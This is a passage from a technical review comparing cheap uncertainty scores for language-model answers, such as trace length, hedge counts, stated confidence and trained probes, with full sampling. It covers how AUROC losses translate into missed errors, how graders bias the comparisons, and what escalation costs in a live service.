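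This lead may be overstated. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, TrAC's AUROC was 0.968 in the main results but only 0.803 in a separate check that used the default settings on about 295 questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The model also got only 79% of the MATH-500 problems right, whereas all the reasoning models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, including Qwen3-8B, got about 95% with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. Many of the wrong traces in Yu and colleagues' test may therefore have reached the token limit before a conclusion. If so, TrAC was partly detecting unfinished traces, which is easier than detecting bad reasoning.

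All eight traces gave the same answer in 7,485 cases, and 243 of those answers were wrong. Agreement cannot separate right from wrong answers in these cases, but the re-elicitation features did so with an AUROC of 0.839. Unfinished work is less likely to explain this result, so TrAC may catch some of the errors that a model repeats every time.

The method transfers well between sets of maths problems. Its average AUROC was 0.897 when the test dataset was left out of training, about the same as when it was included. When the tested model was left out instead, the average was 0.884, with gains within the Qwen3 family but losses for Ministral and Qwen3.5. The method did worse outside maths. On graduate-level science questions and a date-reasoning task, agreement among eight traces beat the re-elicitation features in all five combinations of model and task, averaging 0.791 against 0.685. A predictor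 trained on maths also did worse on other tasks than the best of the simpler methods. Yu and colleagues therefore limit their main claims to mathematics.

The same saving applies to p(True). When Ma and colleagues appended its question to the original response instead of sending a new prompt, the model had to process 88% fewer extra tokens, and calibration was similar.

### Trace length as a signal

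Many providers of reasoning models hide the token probabilities, and some show only a summary of the trace. A service that uses such a model can still measure how much the model wrote. Models usually write more on difficult questions, so wrong answers tend to have longer traces.

In the tests by Braun and colleagues, the number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.686, slightly better than semantic entropy with ten samples. They then sorted the answers into ten groups of similar length and computed the AUROC within each group. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524, because lengths within a group hardly differ. The AUROC of TokUR, which uses five additional passes through the model, fell by 0.094, so length accounted for much of its apparent predictive power. The AUROCs of semantic entropy, average token entropy and U-Lens each fell by less than 0.02.

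Response length is a crude but useful measure of uncertainty for a service, though its reliability varies a lot between tasks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* tested eight model configurations and found that the AUROC of response length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths problems, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues had earlier found 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and attributed the difference to reasoning training. But on MATH-500, length worked just as well for models that were not reasoning, with an average AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.872 for those that were. Task format seems to matter more, because response length varies much more on open-ended problems.

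The AUROC of length also fell by 0.079 to 0.220 when the test moved from MATH-500 to other benchmarks, the largest drop of any score for most of the models. A service with mixed traffic should therefore not rely on a single length threshold.

### Counting hedges and checks

The wording of a trace may be informative too. SELFDOUBT, from Pandey and colleagues, counts phrases that express doubt, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and phrases that introduce a check, such as "let me check". The hedge-to-verify ratio is

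HVR = hedging phrases / (verifying phrases + 1)

A trace with four hedges and one check has a ratio of 2, while one with four hedges and three checks has a ratio of 1. The idea is that doubt is less worrying if the model went on to check its work.

Models express doubt in different ways, so each model needs its own list of phrases. Pandey and colleagues ask several models for suitable words and keep those that most of the models suggest. They then use embeddings to find similar phrases in 90 unlabelled traces from the model they want to score. To compute the full SELFDOUBT score, they convert the ratio and the model's stated confidence to a common scale, then subtract the ratio from the confidence.

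They tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Four of the models provide their full traces and three provide only summaries. These were the average AUROCs:

| Score | All models | Full traces | Summaries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SELFDOUBT | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
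| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |

SELFDOUBT's lead over semantic entropy is statistically significant, but its lead over the combination of length and stated confidence is not. That combination is simpler because it needs no list of phrases.

About a quarter of the traces contained no hedging, and 96.1% of their answers were correct, compared with about 80% overall. The share of such traces ranged from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pandey and colleagues rechecked the 54 answers from hedge-free traces that the benchmarks had marked wrong and judged only eight to be clear mistakes, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. But they didn't recheck the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which may be wrong, so 96.1% is the safer figure.

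Pandey and colleagues did not test SELFDOUBT on open-ended questions, but Yu and colleagues tested it on maths. It averaged 0.776, well below the 0.878 for agreement among eight traces.

Hedge counts may partly measure length, since a longer trace has room for more hedges. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, the number of hedges had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but only 0.474 after a correction for length. That test used a plain count, and dividing by the number of checks may reduce the influence of length. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), wrong traces contained about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones on one of two sets of tasks, after controlling for length. The difference on the other set was not statistically significant.

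Hedges also don't reliably show how confident the model is internally. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive each step of a trace sounded with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The wording matched the estimates poorly, and the estimates disagreed with each other. On one set of expert-level questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from hidden states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from resampled steps, but the model answered only 11% of the questions correctly. Hedges could still help predict errors, but their absence doesn't prove that the model was internally confident.

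### How much a second trace adds

If a service can run one extra trace, the best use of it is probably to combine agreement between the traces' answers with stated confidence. Del and colleagues tested this on three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, using 17 tasks. They generated ten traces per question, prompting the model to state its confidence with each answer, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the ten to measure how each score improved with more traces.

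With several traces, stated confidence is the average over the traces that gave the most common answer. The combined score is

combined score = (self-consistency + average stated confidence) / 2

If two traces agree and state confidences of 95% and 85%, the score is (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95. If they disagree, the method picks one answer at random. If the stated confidence for that answer is 90%, the score is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70.

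The table shows the average AUROC for each group of tasks. The science group includes health, economics and engineering, and the humanities group includes law and business.

| Score and number of traces | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, one | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, two | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, eight | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
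| Self-consistency, two | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, eight | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, two | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, eight | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In every group, combining self-consistency and stated confidence from two traces worked better than using either score alone from eight. Six more traces added 0.042 in mathematics but only about 0.02 elsewhere. With two traces, self-consistency can take only two values, so most questions are tied, and stated confidence helps to separate them. As the number of traces grows, the two scores rank questions more similarly and combining them adds less. The exact weights hardly matter as long as both scores are used.

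Self-consistency did worse on average than stated confidence from the same number of traces, but it did better on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. It scored 0.826 against 0.672 with two traces and 0.900 against 0.817 with eight, though these results are uncertain because the test had only 60 problems. With eight traces, it also did better on law (0.668 against 0.594) and was ahead by less than 0.01 in physics and engineering.

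Reasoning may weaken self-consistency. Del and colleagues found that, for the same total number of tokens, self-consistency worked much worse for gpt-oss-20b with extended reasoning than with brief reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* offers a possible explanation. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter one. On the other benchmarks, the AUROC of agreement fell by about 0.06 for both models. Welch and colleagues found the opposite for most questions about images, so the effect may depend on the task.

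Models also make fewer errors when they reason. Across the same ten comparisons, the share of problems that models answered correctly in fewer than half of eight samples fell from 37% to 14%. Users can therefore end up with fewer undetected errors even when the agreement score is worse at detecting them.

A second trace roughly doubles the compute a query needs, so a service might draw one only when the first looks doubtful. TrAC avoids the second trace but needs labelled answers and token probabilities, which the combined score doesn't. The published figures don't show which is more reliable. On GSM8K, for example, agreement among eight traces scored 0.849 in Yu and colleagues' test and 0.707 in Del and colleagues', so differences between the models and set-ups are larger than most of the differences between methods.

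## How much reliability the substitutes lose

Studies that compare a substitute directly with full sampling report changes in AUROC ranging from a loss of 0.29 to a gain of 0.32. The table gives one comparison per study, or two where a study found very different results with different models or training data. Substitutes that need no labels (answers marked right or wrong) come first, and the largest loss is at the top of each group.

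| Study | Task and models | Full sampling | Substitute | Difference | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Maths word problems, eight models | 0.87 (semantic entropy) | 0.58 (p(True)) | −0.29 | No |
| Ou and colleagues | Trivia, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.815 (similarity of samples) | 0.618 (probability of the answer) | −0.20 | No |
| Phillips and colleagues | Trivia, four models | 0.826 (semantic entropy) | 0.745 (semantic entropy probe) | −0.081 | No |
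| Del and colleagues | Maths, three reasoning models | 0.794 (agreement, eight traces) | 0.713 (stated confidence, one trace) | −0.081 | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Questions about news, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.761 (semantic entropy) | 0.750 (Logit Magnitude, early stop) | −0.011 | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Unseen factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.702 (agreement, 20 samples) | 0.697 (predictor trained on agreement) | −0.005 | No |
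| Cao and colleagues | Trivia and Google queries, seven models | 0.824 (semantic entropy, 16 extra answers) | 0.820 (probability of the greedy answer) | −0.004 | No |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Short questions, six models | 0.707 (semantic entropy) | 0.721 (G-NLL) | +0.014 | No |
| Braun and colleagues | Four benchmarks, reasoning models | 0.678 (semantic entropy) | 0.711 (U-Lens) | +0.033 | No |
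| Ye and colleagues | Function calls, eight models | 0.72 (semantic entropy) | 0.76 (G-NLL) | +0.04 | No |
| Pandey and colleagues | Multiple choice, seven reasoning models | 0.741 (semantic entropy) | 0.790 (SELFDOUBT) | +0.049 | No |
| Ou and colleagues | Trivia, Qwen3-4B | 0.757 (similarity of samples) | 0.847 (probability of the answer) | +0.09 | No |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Five datasets, six models | 0.790 (semantic entropy) | 0.687 (classifier on activations) | −0.103 | Yes |
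| Phillips and colleagues | Trivia, four models | 0.826 (semantic entropy) | 0.801 (error-trained probe) | −0.025 | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Maths, six reasoning models | 0.878 (agreement, eight traces) | 0.894 (TrAC) | +0.016 | Yes |
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | Trivia, four models | 0.79 to 0.84 (semantic entropy) | 0.87 to 0.90 (linear probe) | +0.03 to +0.11 | Yes |
| Ni and colleagues | Unseen factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.702 (agreement, 20 samples) | 0.845 (EliCal) | +0.143 | Yes |
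| Obeso and colleagues | Long answers, Llama 70B | 0.714 (semantic entropy) | 0.867 (linear probe) | +0.153 | Yes |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Mixed questions, twelve models | 0.56 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.88 (SAPLMA) | +0.32 | Yes |

Without labels, seven of the twelve differences are smaller than 0.05, and in four of the other five the substitute did worse than sampling. With labels, five of the seven substitutes did better than sampling. But most of the gains come from papers that introduced the substitute, and one of the larger losses comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who were defending semantic entropy.

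### What a loss of AUROC means in missed errors

A drop in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75 sounds small, but it can mean that a service catches a fifth fewer errors. To convert one into the other, suppose that the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.80 then puts the two averages 1.19 standard deviations apart. If the service accepts false alarms on 10% of right answers, its threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average right answer. That is 0.09 above the average wrong answer, so slightly fewer than half of the wrong answers exceed it. In general,

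share of errors caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.28)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula gives 46% for an AUROC of 0.80 and 37% for 0.75.

Now take 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong. The service flags 900 right answers by mistake in every row below.

| AUROC | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Error rate among the rest |
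| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 702 | 298 | 44% | 3.5% |
| 0.85 | 573 | 427 | 39% | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 464 | 536 | 34% | 6.2% |
| 0.75 | 372 | 628 | 29% | 7.2% |
| 0.70 | 295 | 705 | 25% | 8.0% |

A drop from 0.80 to 0.75 lets 92 more errors through. The service could catch them by lowering its threshold, but it would then flag about 1,330 correct answers instead of 900. The relative loss is larger if the service can tolerate few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the better score catches 128 errors and the worse one catches 85, a third fewer.

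Phillips and colleagues found that a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored lower on trivia than semantic entropy itself. By the same formula, using the probe would reduce the errors caught from about 518 to 363. Near an AUROC of 0.80, a difference of 0.01 changes the number caught by only about 20 errors in 1,000.

Real scores are not exactly normal, but the formula can be quite accurate. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes had AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.905 on long answers. From these values, the formula predicts that the probes catch 69% and 72% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate, and they actually caught 68% and 72%. The formula is less suitable for semantic entropy, because many answers score exactly zero. If 40% of the wrong answers score zero, no threshold above zero can catch more than 60% of the errors.

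### A benchmark where sampling usually wins

Ou and colleagues' trivia results include both a large loss and a large gain for the same substitute. They tested two sizes each of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were TriviaQA, the maths problems in GSM8K, and HumanEval, which has 164 Python programming problems graded by running the code. The four small models answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning.

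Deg and EigV, the two best methods overall, both use the similarity between every pair of sampled answers. Deg is one minus the average similarity, and EigV turns the similarities into a soft count of distinct meanings. The table compares EigV's AUROC on TriviaQA with the AUROCs of two scores that need only one answer.

| Model | EigV, direct | Probability, direct | p(True), direct | EigV, reasoning | Probability, reasoning | p(True), reasoning |
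| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.650 | 0.844 | 0.692 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.882 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.815 | 0.618 | 0.523 | 0.812 | 0.667 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.836 | 0.597 | 0.487 | 0.856 | 0.604 | 0.493 |

EigV beat the probability of the answer in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by at least 0.14. The exception, Qwen3 4B answering directly, contradicts the paper's statement that Deg and EigV "consistently outperform" the other approaches. The margins of error on these figures are below 0.02, so chance does not explain the reversal.

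Differences in answer length don't seem to explain the weak results for Llama either. Perplexity, which corrects for length, scored only about 0.01 higher than the plain probability on both Llama models.

On GSM8K with reasoning, EigV again beat the probability of the answer for all four small models, by 0.08 to 0.21. BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's own evaluation of its answer, did best for all four and reached 0.93 for both Qwen3 models. When the models answered GSM8K directly, they apparently got only a few per cent of the problems right, so those AUROCs are very uncertain.

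On HumanEval, EigV and the answer's probability were both close to chance for the Qwen3 models. With Qwen3 4B answering directly, both scored 0.48, while BSDetector scored 0.76. These scores are uncertain by about 0.04 or 0.05 because HumanEval has few problems.

The results for DeepSeek-V3 matter most for a large service, and they are poor. Ou and colleagues could only test methods that use nothing but the text of the answers. On TriviaQA, EigV had an AUROC of 0.57 and the best method, BSDetector, had 0.58. On HumanEval, EigV scored 0.41, which is below chance. When full sampling works this badly, a substitute has little reliability to lose. Ou and colleagues nevertheless report that, on trivia, the methods performed better on average for DeepSeek-V3 than for the small models. That average includes two measures that rise with the model's accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3 answered many more questions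 correctly. By AUROC, the sampling methods were mostly worse at picking out DeepSeek-V3's errors than those of the small models.

The paper doesn't state how many answers it sampled, at what temperature, or how it graded the trivia answers. It also includes no trained probes, so its results don't cover the last seven rows of the comparison table.

### Graders that penalise long answers

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from the way they decide which answers are right. Many use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that sequence, recall is the share of the reference's words, and the F1 score combines them:

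F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris", the F1 is 1. If it writes "The capital of France is Paris", the recall is still 1 but the precision is 1/6, so the F1 is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, a common choice, the grader marks this correct answer wrong. If the reference is instead the full sentence and the model writes "The capital of France is Lyon", five of the six words match, so the F1 is 0.83 and the grader accepts the incorrect answer.

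Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when such mistakes distort a comparison. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.75 becomes 0.70. The gap shrinks, but the better score still comes out ahead.

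That is no longer guaranteed if the grader's mistakes and the score depend on the same thing, such as length. Suppose a model writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are right. Length is then useless for finding errors, with a true AUROC of 0.5. But if the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 correct long answers, it marks 70 long answers and 50 short ones as wrong, and the measured AUROC of length rises to 0.60. These mistakes similarly inflate the measured AUROC of any uncertainty score that rises with length.

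The probability of an answer depends on its length, because every extra token lowers it. In translation tests with Llama 3.1 8B, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) fitted a line to each uncertainty score as a function of output length. From Czech to English, the slope was 0.47 for the score based on the whole output's probability and −0.07 for perplexity. Sampling alone doesn't remove the dependence on length. The entropy over sampled strings had a slope of 0.45, which fell to almost zero after the entropy was corrected for length.

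Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four question datasets, using seven methods to grade the answers. The ranking of the scores changed with the grading method. Answer length alone was competitive when the method compared words or embeddings, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also moved a lot in the ranking. On 450 answers that people had checked, grades from language models matched the human grades most closely.

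*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much this can affect the choice between one answer and ten. It compared perplexity with ten-sample semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, grading the same answers with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o mini. The models saw either no example answers or five examples of the expected format. These are average AUROCs over three question datasets:

| Model and prompt | Semantic entropy, ROUGE-L | Perplexity, ROUGE-L | Semantic entropy, judge | Perplexity, judge |
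| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, no examples | 0.751 | 0.715 | 0.760 | 0.725 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.712 | 0.570 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.750 | 0.806 | 0.732 | 0.645 |

With five examples on Mistral, perplexity beats semantic entropy by 0.056 when ROUGE-L is the grader but loses by 0.087 when the judge is. The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Google queries, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original score.

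The examples also made a difference, raising the results for perplexity under the judge by 0.059 for Llama and 0.075 for Mistral, but those for semantic entropy by only 0.013 and 0.020. A fixed answer format leaves less variation in wording, which particularly helps scores based on token probabilities. So tests with short, uniform answers probably make single-answer scores look better than they would in a chat service, where answers vary more.

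Grading does not explain every result that favours single answers. Aichberger and colleagues tested six models on short answers, and G-NLL beat the best sampling score for five of them with a word-overlap grader and for five with Llama as the grader.

Length can also be a real sign of error. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that the average and spread of answer lengths can rival semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues found that length came last under model-based judges, but they used the length of one answer, while a spread of lengths requires several answers and is itself a crude measure of disagreement. Wrong function calls and wrong reasoning traces also tend to be longer, so removing the effect of length from a score can make it less useful on those tasks.

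Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model to judge answers and to compute an uncertainty score could inflate the score's measured performance, because the judge and the score may share the same mistakes. Trained substitutes can have a similar problem. If one grader labels both the training and the test answers, a probe can learn to predict the grader's mistakes, and those predictions will be counted as correct. Shelmanov and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their uncertainty head on GPT-4o's labels.

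### Different samples, labels and questions

The number of samples and the sampling temperature can each change which method performs better. In Cao and colleagues' tests on Google queries, the probability of the greedy answer scored 0.026 higher than semantic entropy computed from two extra answers, but 0.030 lower than semantic entropy computed from sixteen. G-NLL's lead on function calls disappeared when Ye and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5.

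How well a substitute does also depends on which sampling method it is compared with. The largest gain in the comparison table is over SelfCheckGPT, whose results vary a lot. In Ou and colleagues' tests on trivia with direct answers, SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.65 and 0.83 for the four small models, but 0.48 for DeepSeek-V3. A substitute's lead over it depends heavily on the models and questions chosen.

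Most of the gains for trained substitutes also come from comparing a score trained on labels with one that was not. This comparison is fair for a company that already has labels and wants the best score for the least computation. But it doesn't show that one answer contains as much information as ten, and even TrAC improved when Yu and colleagues combined it with eight traces.

Labels also help less on unfamiliar questions, as Stacey and colleagues found. The gains in the comparison table are therefore closer to what a service could expect on questions similar to its labelled ones than on all its traffic.

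### Good ranking with poor calibration

A substitute can rank answers as well as full sampling and still give misleading percentages. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 4B answering directly, p(True) had the highest AUROC of the 16 methods that Ou and colleagues tested, 0.858, but its expected calibration error was 0.53. The probability of the answer ranked answers almost as well, with a calibration error of 0.22.

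A score can also have a low calibration error but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. On DeepSeek-V3's trivia answers, Ecc, another score based on the similarity of samples, had almost the right average confidence, with a calibration error of only 0.03, but its AUROC was 0.48, which is no better than chance.

Full sampling is not well calibrated either. For Qwen3 4B's direct answers, semantic entropy had a calibration error of 0.51 and EigV 0.38. With reasoning, these errors fell to 0.08 and 0.13, while the error for the probability of the answer rose to 0.44. Ou and colleagues don't explain how they converted scores without a fixed upper limit, such as entropy, into confidences between 0 and 1, and the calibration error depends heavily on that step. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, rescale Logit Magnitude so that the lowest and highest scores in the training data become 0 and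 1, which means a score of 0.7 is not a 70% chance of error.

Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower average uncertainty, which they took as a sign of better calibration. But a model's uncertainty also falls when it repeats its mistakes more consistently, and that makes its calibration worse.

Poor calibration is much easier to correct than poor ranking. A service can correct it by fitting a conversion from score to probability on answers marked right or wrong. Even a substitute trained without labels therefore needs some labeled answers before a service can show users its score as a percentage.

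The fitted conversion can become wrong when the traffic changes, even if the score ranks answers as well as before. In the earlier example with AUROC 0.80, 34% of the flagged answers were wrong. If harder questions double the wrong answers to 2,000 in 10,000, the same threshold catches about 927 errors and flags 800 right answers, so 54% of flagged answers are wrong. A service that still reported 34% would understate the risk. New kinds of question can also make both ranking and calibration worse, as they did for the models that Xi and colleagues trained to state a probe's confidence. Refitting the conversion on the new questions could reduce the calibration error, but it would not recover the lost AUROC.

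## Using cheap scores in a live service

A service can give every answer a score that takes little compute and draw more samples only when the score leaves the answer in doubt. This is called escalation. Most queries then need little more compute than they would without any uncertainty estimate, but the extra sampling can't catch errors in answers that the score fails to flag.

### What escalation costs

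If a service escalates a share r of its queries and draws K extra samples for each, the average number of generations per query is

1 + r × K

If a service escalates a fifth of its queries and draws ten extra samples for each of those, it averages 3 generations per query instead of 11. Sharing the prompt across samples reduces the cost further. At the list prices used earlier, full sampling in the document example costs 4.3 times as much as one answer, while escalating a fifth of queries costs 1.7 times as much on average. In the reasoning example, the factor falls from 10.9 to 3.0.

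The formula assumes that doubtful queries produce outputs as long as the others. With reasoning models these outputs are probably longer, since wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. If the escalated traces are 1.5 times the average length, the compute per query rises to 1 + 0.2 × 10 × 1.5 = 4 average generations. Users whose queries are escalated also wait about twice as long, because the extra samples can start only after the first answer is complete.

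The second stage can also be a search, a human check or a longer attempt by the same model. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* describes how to raise a model's reasoning effort partway through a conversation while keeping the cached prompt. Raising the effort may produce a better answer, but unlike repeated sampling, it doesn't measure how much the model's answers disagree.

### Errors that never reach the second stage

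Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the cheap score marks 2,000 answers as doubtful, including 600 of the wrong ones. The second stage checks only those 2,000, so it cannot catch the other 400 errors. If it catches half of the 600, the service catches 30% of all errors. Full sampling on every query would catch 46% at an AUROC of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 10%. To match that, the second stage would have to catch 77% of the 600. It can use a looser threshold to do so, since only 1,400 of the 9,000 right answers reach it.

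The normal-distribution model from the previous section gives the share of errors that reach the second stage. The table assumes that 10% of answers are wrong and that K is 10.

| Share escalated | Generations per query | Errors reached, AUROC 0.70 | Errors reached, AUROC 0.80 | Errors reached, AUROC 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 | 26% | 38% | 56% |
| 20% | 3 | 42% | 57% | 76% |
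| 40% | 5 | 66% | 79% | 92% |

At an AUROC of 0.80, raising the escalated share from 20% to 40% captures 22% more of the errors and adds two generations per query. Raising the cheap score's AUROC to 0.90 does almost as much without extra samples, so improving the score can be worth a lot of effort.

A service could save more compute by withholding the most doubtful answers without sampling at all. But at an AUROC of 0.80, about half of the most doubtful 5% would be right, so the service would withhold many correct answers.

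Escalating to repeated sampling catches few of the errors that a model makes every time. Answers with these errors often score well enough to avoid escalation, and extra samples would repeat the same errors anyway. A second model is more useful for catching them.

### Earlier methods for deciding when to stop

Most research on when to draw more samples aims instead to improve the answer. The model writes several reasoning traces and the system returns the most common final answer. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a version, proposed by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2023, that draws traces one at a time and stops once the answers agree enough.

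That method, Adaptive Consistency, applies what *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) calls a Beta stopping rule to the running majority vote. Roughly, the rule estimates the probability that the leading answer really is more common than the runner-up. If every split between the two was equally plausible beforehand and all the answers so far are identical, that probability is 94% after three answers and 97% after four. A 95% cut-off therefore requires at least four traces, even for an easy question.

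*Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) lists two successors. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency draws answers in fixed-size batches and stops when the answers in a batch agree well enough. Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency varies the sampling budget by question. The paper's own method uses the model's activations to judge how difficult a question is.

### Learning to decide from one trace

In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the decision after a single trace. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. (This is a different group from Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, who wrote the Apple study.)

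The model first writes a complete trace and an answer. The method then splits the trace into sentences and estimates how probable each answer option was after each sentence. An option's score is the average log-probability of its tokens, given the question and the trace up to that point, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If four options have scores of −0.2, −1.6, −3 and −3, their probabilities are 0.73, 0.18, 0.04 and 0.04. The probabilities after successive sentences show how the model's preference changed over the trace.

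Each sentence gets 32 features. Twelve are numeric, including:

- a confidence figure from the option probabilities
- the average entropy of the next-token distribution during the sentence
- the change in each of these since the previous sentence
- how much the confidence has varied over the last few sentences
- the length of the trace so far

The other twenty are measures of the text, such as the number of hedges, expressions of certainty and logical connectors, the amount of punctuation and digits, and the overlap with the question and its options.

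A small recurrent network, which processes the sentences in order, combines the features into an estimate p̂ of the probability that the answer is right. The decision rule is

accept the answer if p̂ ≥ τ, otherwise draw more traces

The second stage is dynamic voting, which samples up to ten traces and stops once enough of them agree. To set the threshold τ, Xiong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 on 500 questions with known answers. They chose the value that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the best.

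They trained the network only on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. For the other three datasets they reset the threshold and changed nothing else. These are the results for GPT-OSS 20B on 1,000 new questions from each dataset:

| Dataset | Threshold | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 0.65 | 83.0% | 1,026 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 0.60 | 70.4% | 983 |
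| MathQA (maths problems) | 0.20 | 84.7% | 629 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.80 | 90.0% | 536 |

(A second set of results in the paper gives 1,070 tokens for the same method on MedQA.)

The method used 71.7% fewer tokens than drawing ten traces for every question, and its accuracy was 0.41 percentage points lower, with a margin of 0.58. Compared with dynamic voting on every question, it used 36.6% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 0.31 points lower, with the same margin. Relative to the ten-trace baseline, this token use is equivalent to about 2.8 traces per question for the method and 4.5 for dynamic voting. By the cost formula, this is consistent with escalating between a fifth and two fifths of questions.

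The savings were larger for models whose right and wrong traces looked clearly different, such as GPT-OSS 20B, and smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, whose signals were noisier. GPT-OSS used an average of 884 tokens per question with numeric features alone, 911 with text features alone, and 805 with both, at almost the same accuracy. Text features alone therefore work nearly as well as numeric ones, which is useful when a model's token probabilities are hidden.

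Accuracy barely changed in these results, but none of the baselines accepts every first answer, so it is unclear how much the second stage contributed. On MathQA, a threshold of only 0.20 kept accuracy close to the best. Either extra traces rarely improved the answer there, or the network underestimated how often the model was right on unfamiliar questions. The study measures the accuracy of the final answers but not how many wrong answers were accepted without a flag, a figure needed for warning users.

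Scoring every option after every sentence also takes forward passes that aren't included in a count of generated tokens. These passes should be fairly short if the server reuses the stored keys and values for the trace. But the scoring requires a list of options, so the method would need a different confidence signal for open questions. Xiong and colleagues note that it is untested on open-ended generation, long texts and dialogue.

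### One threshold for mixed traffic

The four thresholds range from 0.20 to 0.80, which is a problem for a service that receives a mix of all four kinds of question. Ye and colleagues argue that setting a separate threshold for each type of request is generally impractical. They also explain why testing each task separately can be misleading. Accuracy on a mixture of tasks is the weighted average of the accuracies on each task, but AUROC can't be averaged this way because it also compares wrong answers on one task with right answers on another.

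For example, suppose that on easy questions every right answer has an uncertainty score of 0.1 and every wrong one 0.2, while on hard questions the scores are 0.5 and 0.6. The AUROC is 1 within each type. In a mixture with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, the AUROC falls to 0.75 because wrong easy answers have lower scores than right hard ones. With a threshold of 0.3, the service would escalate every hard question and no easy one.

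A service should therefore choose its score and threshold on a sample of its real traffic. It can also use a parser to reject invalid function calls before scoring them, since those calls never run. About 3.4% of the outputs in Ye and colleagues' combined test were not valid code.

### Making the escalated stage smaller

The cost formula also falls if each escalated query needs fewer samples. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, do this by giving confident traces more weight in the vote. After each trace, the model judges whether its answer is correct. This takes about 20 tokens of instructions and one token of output. The weight of trace i is

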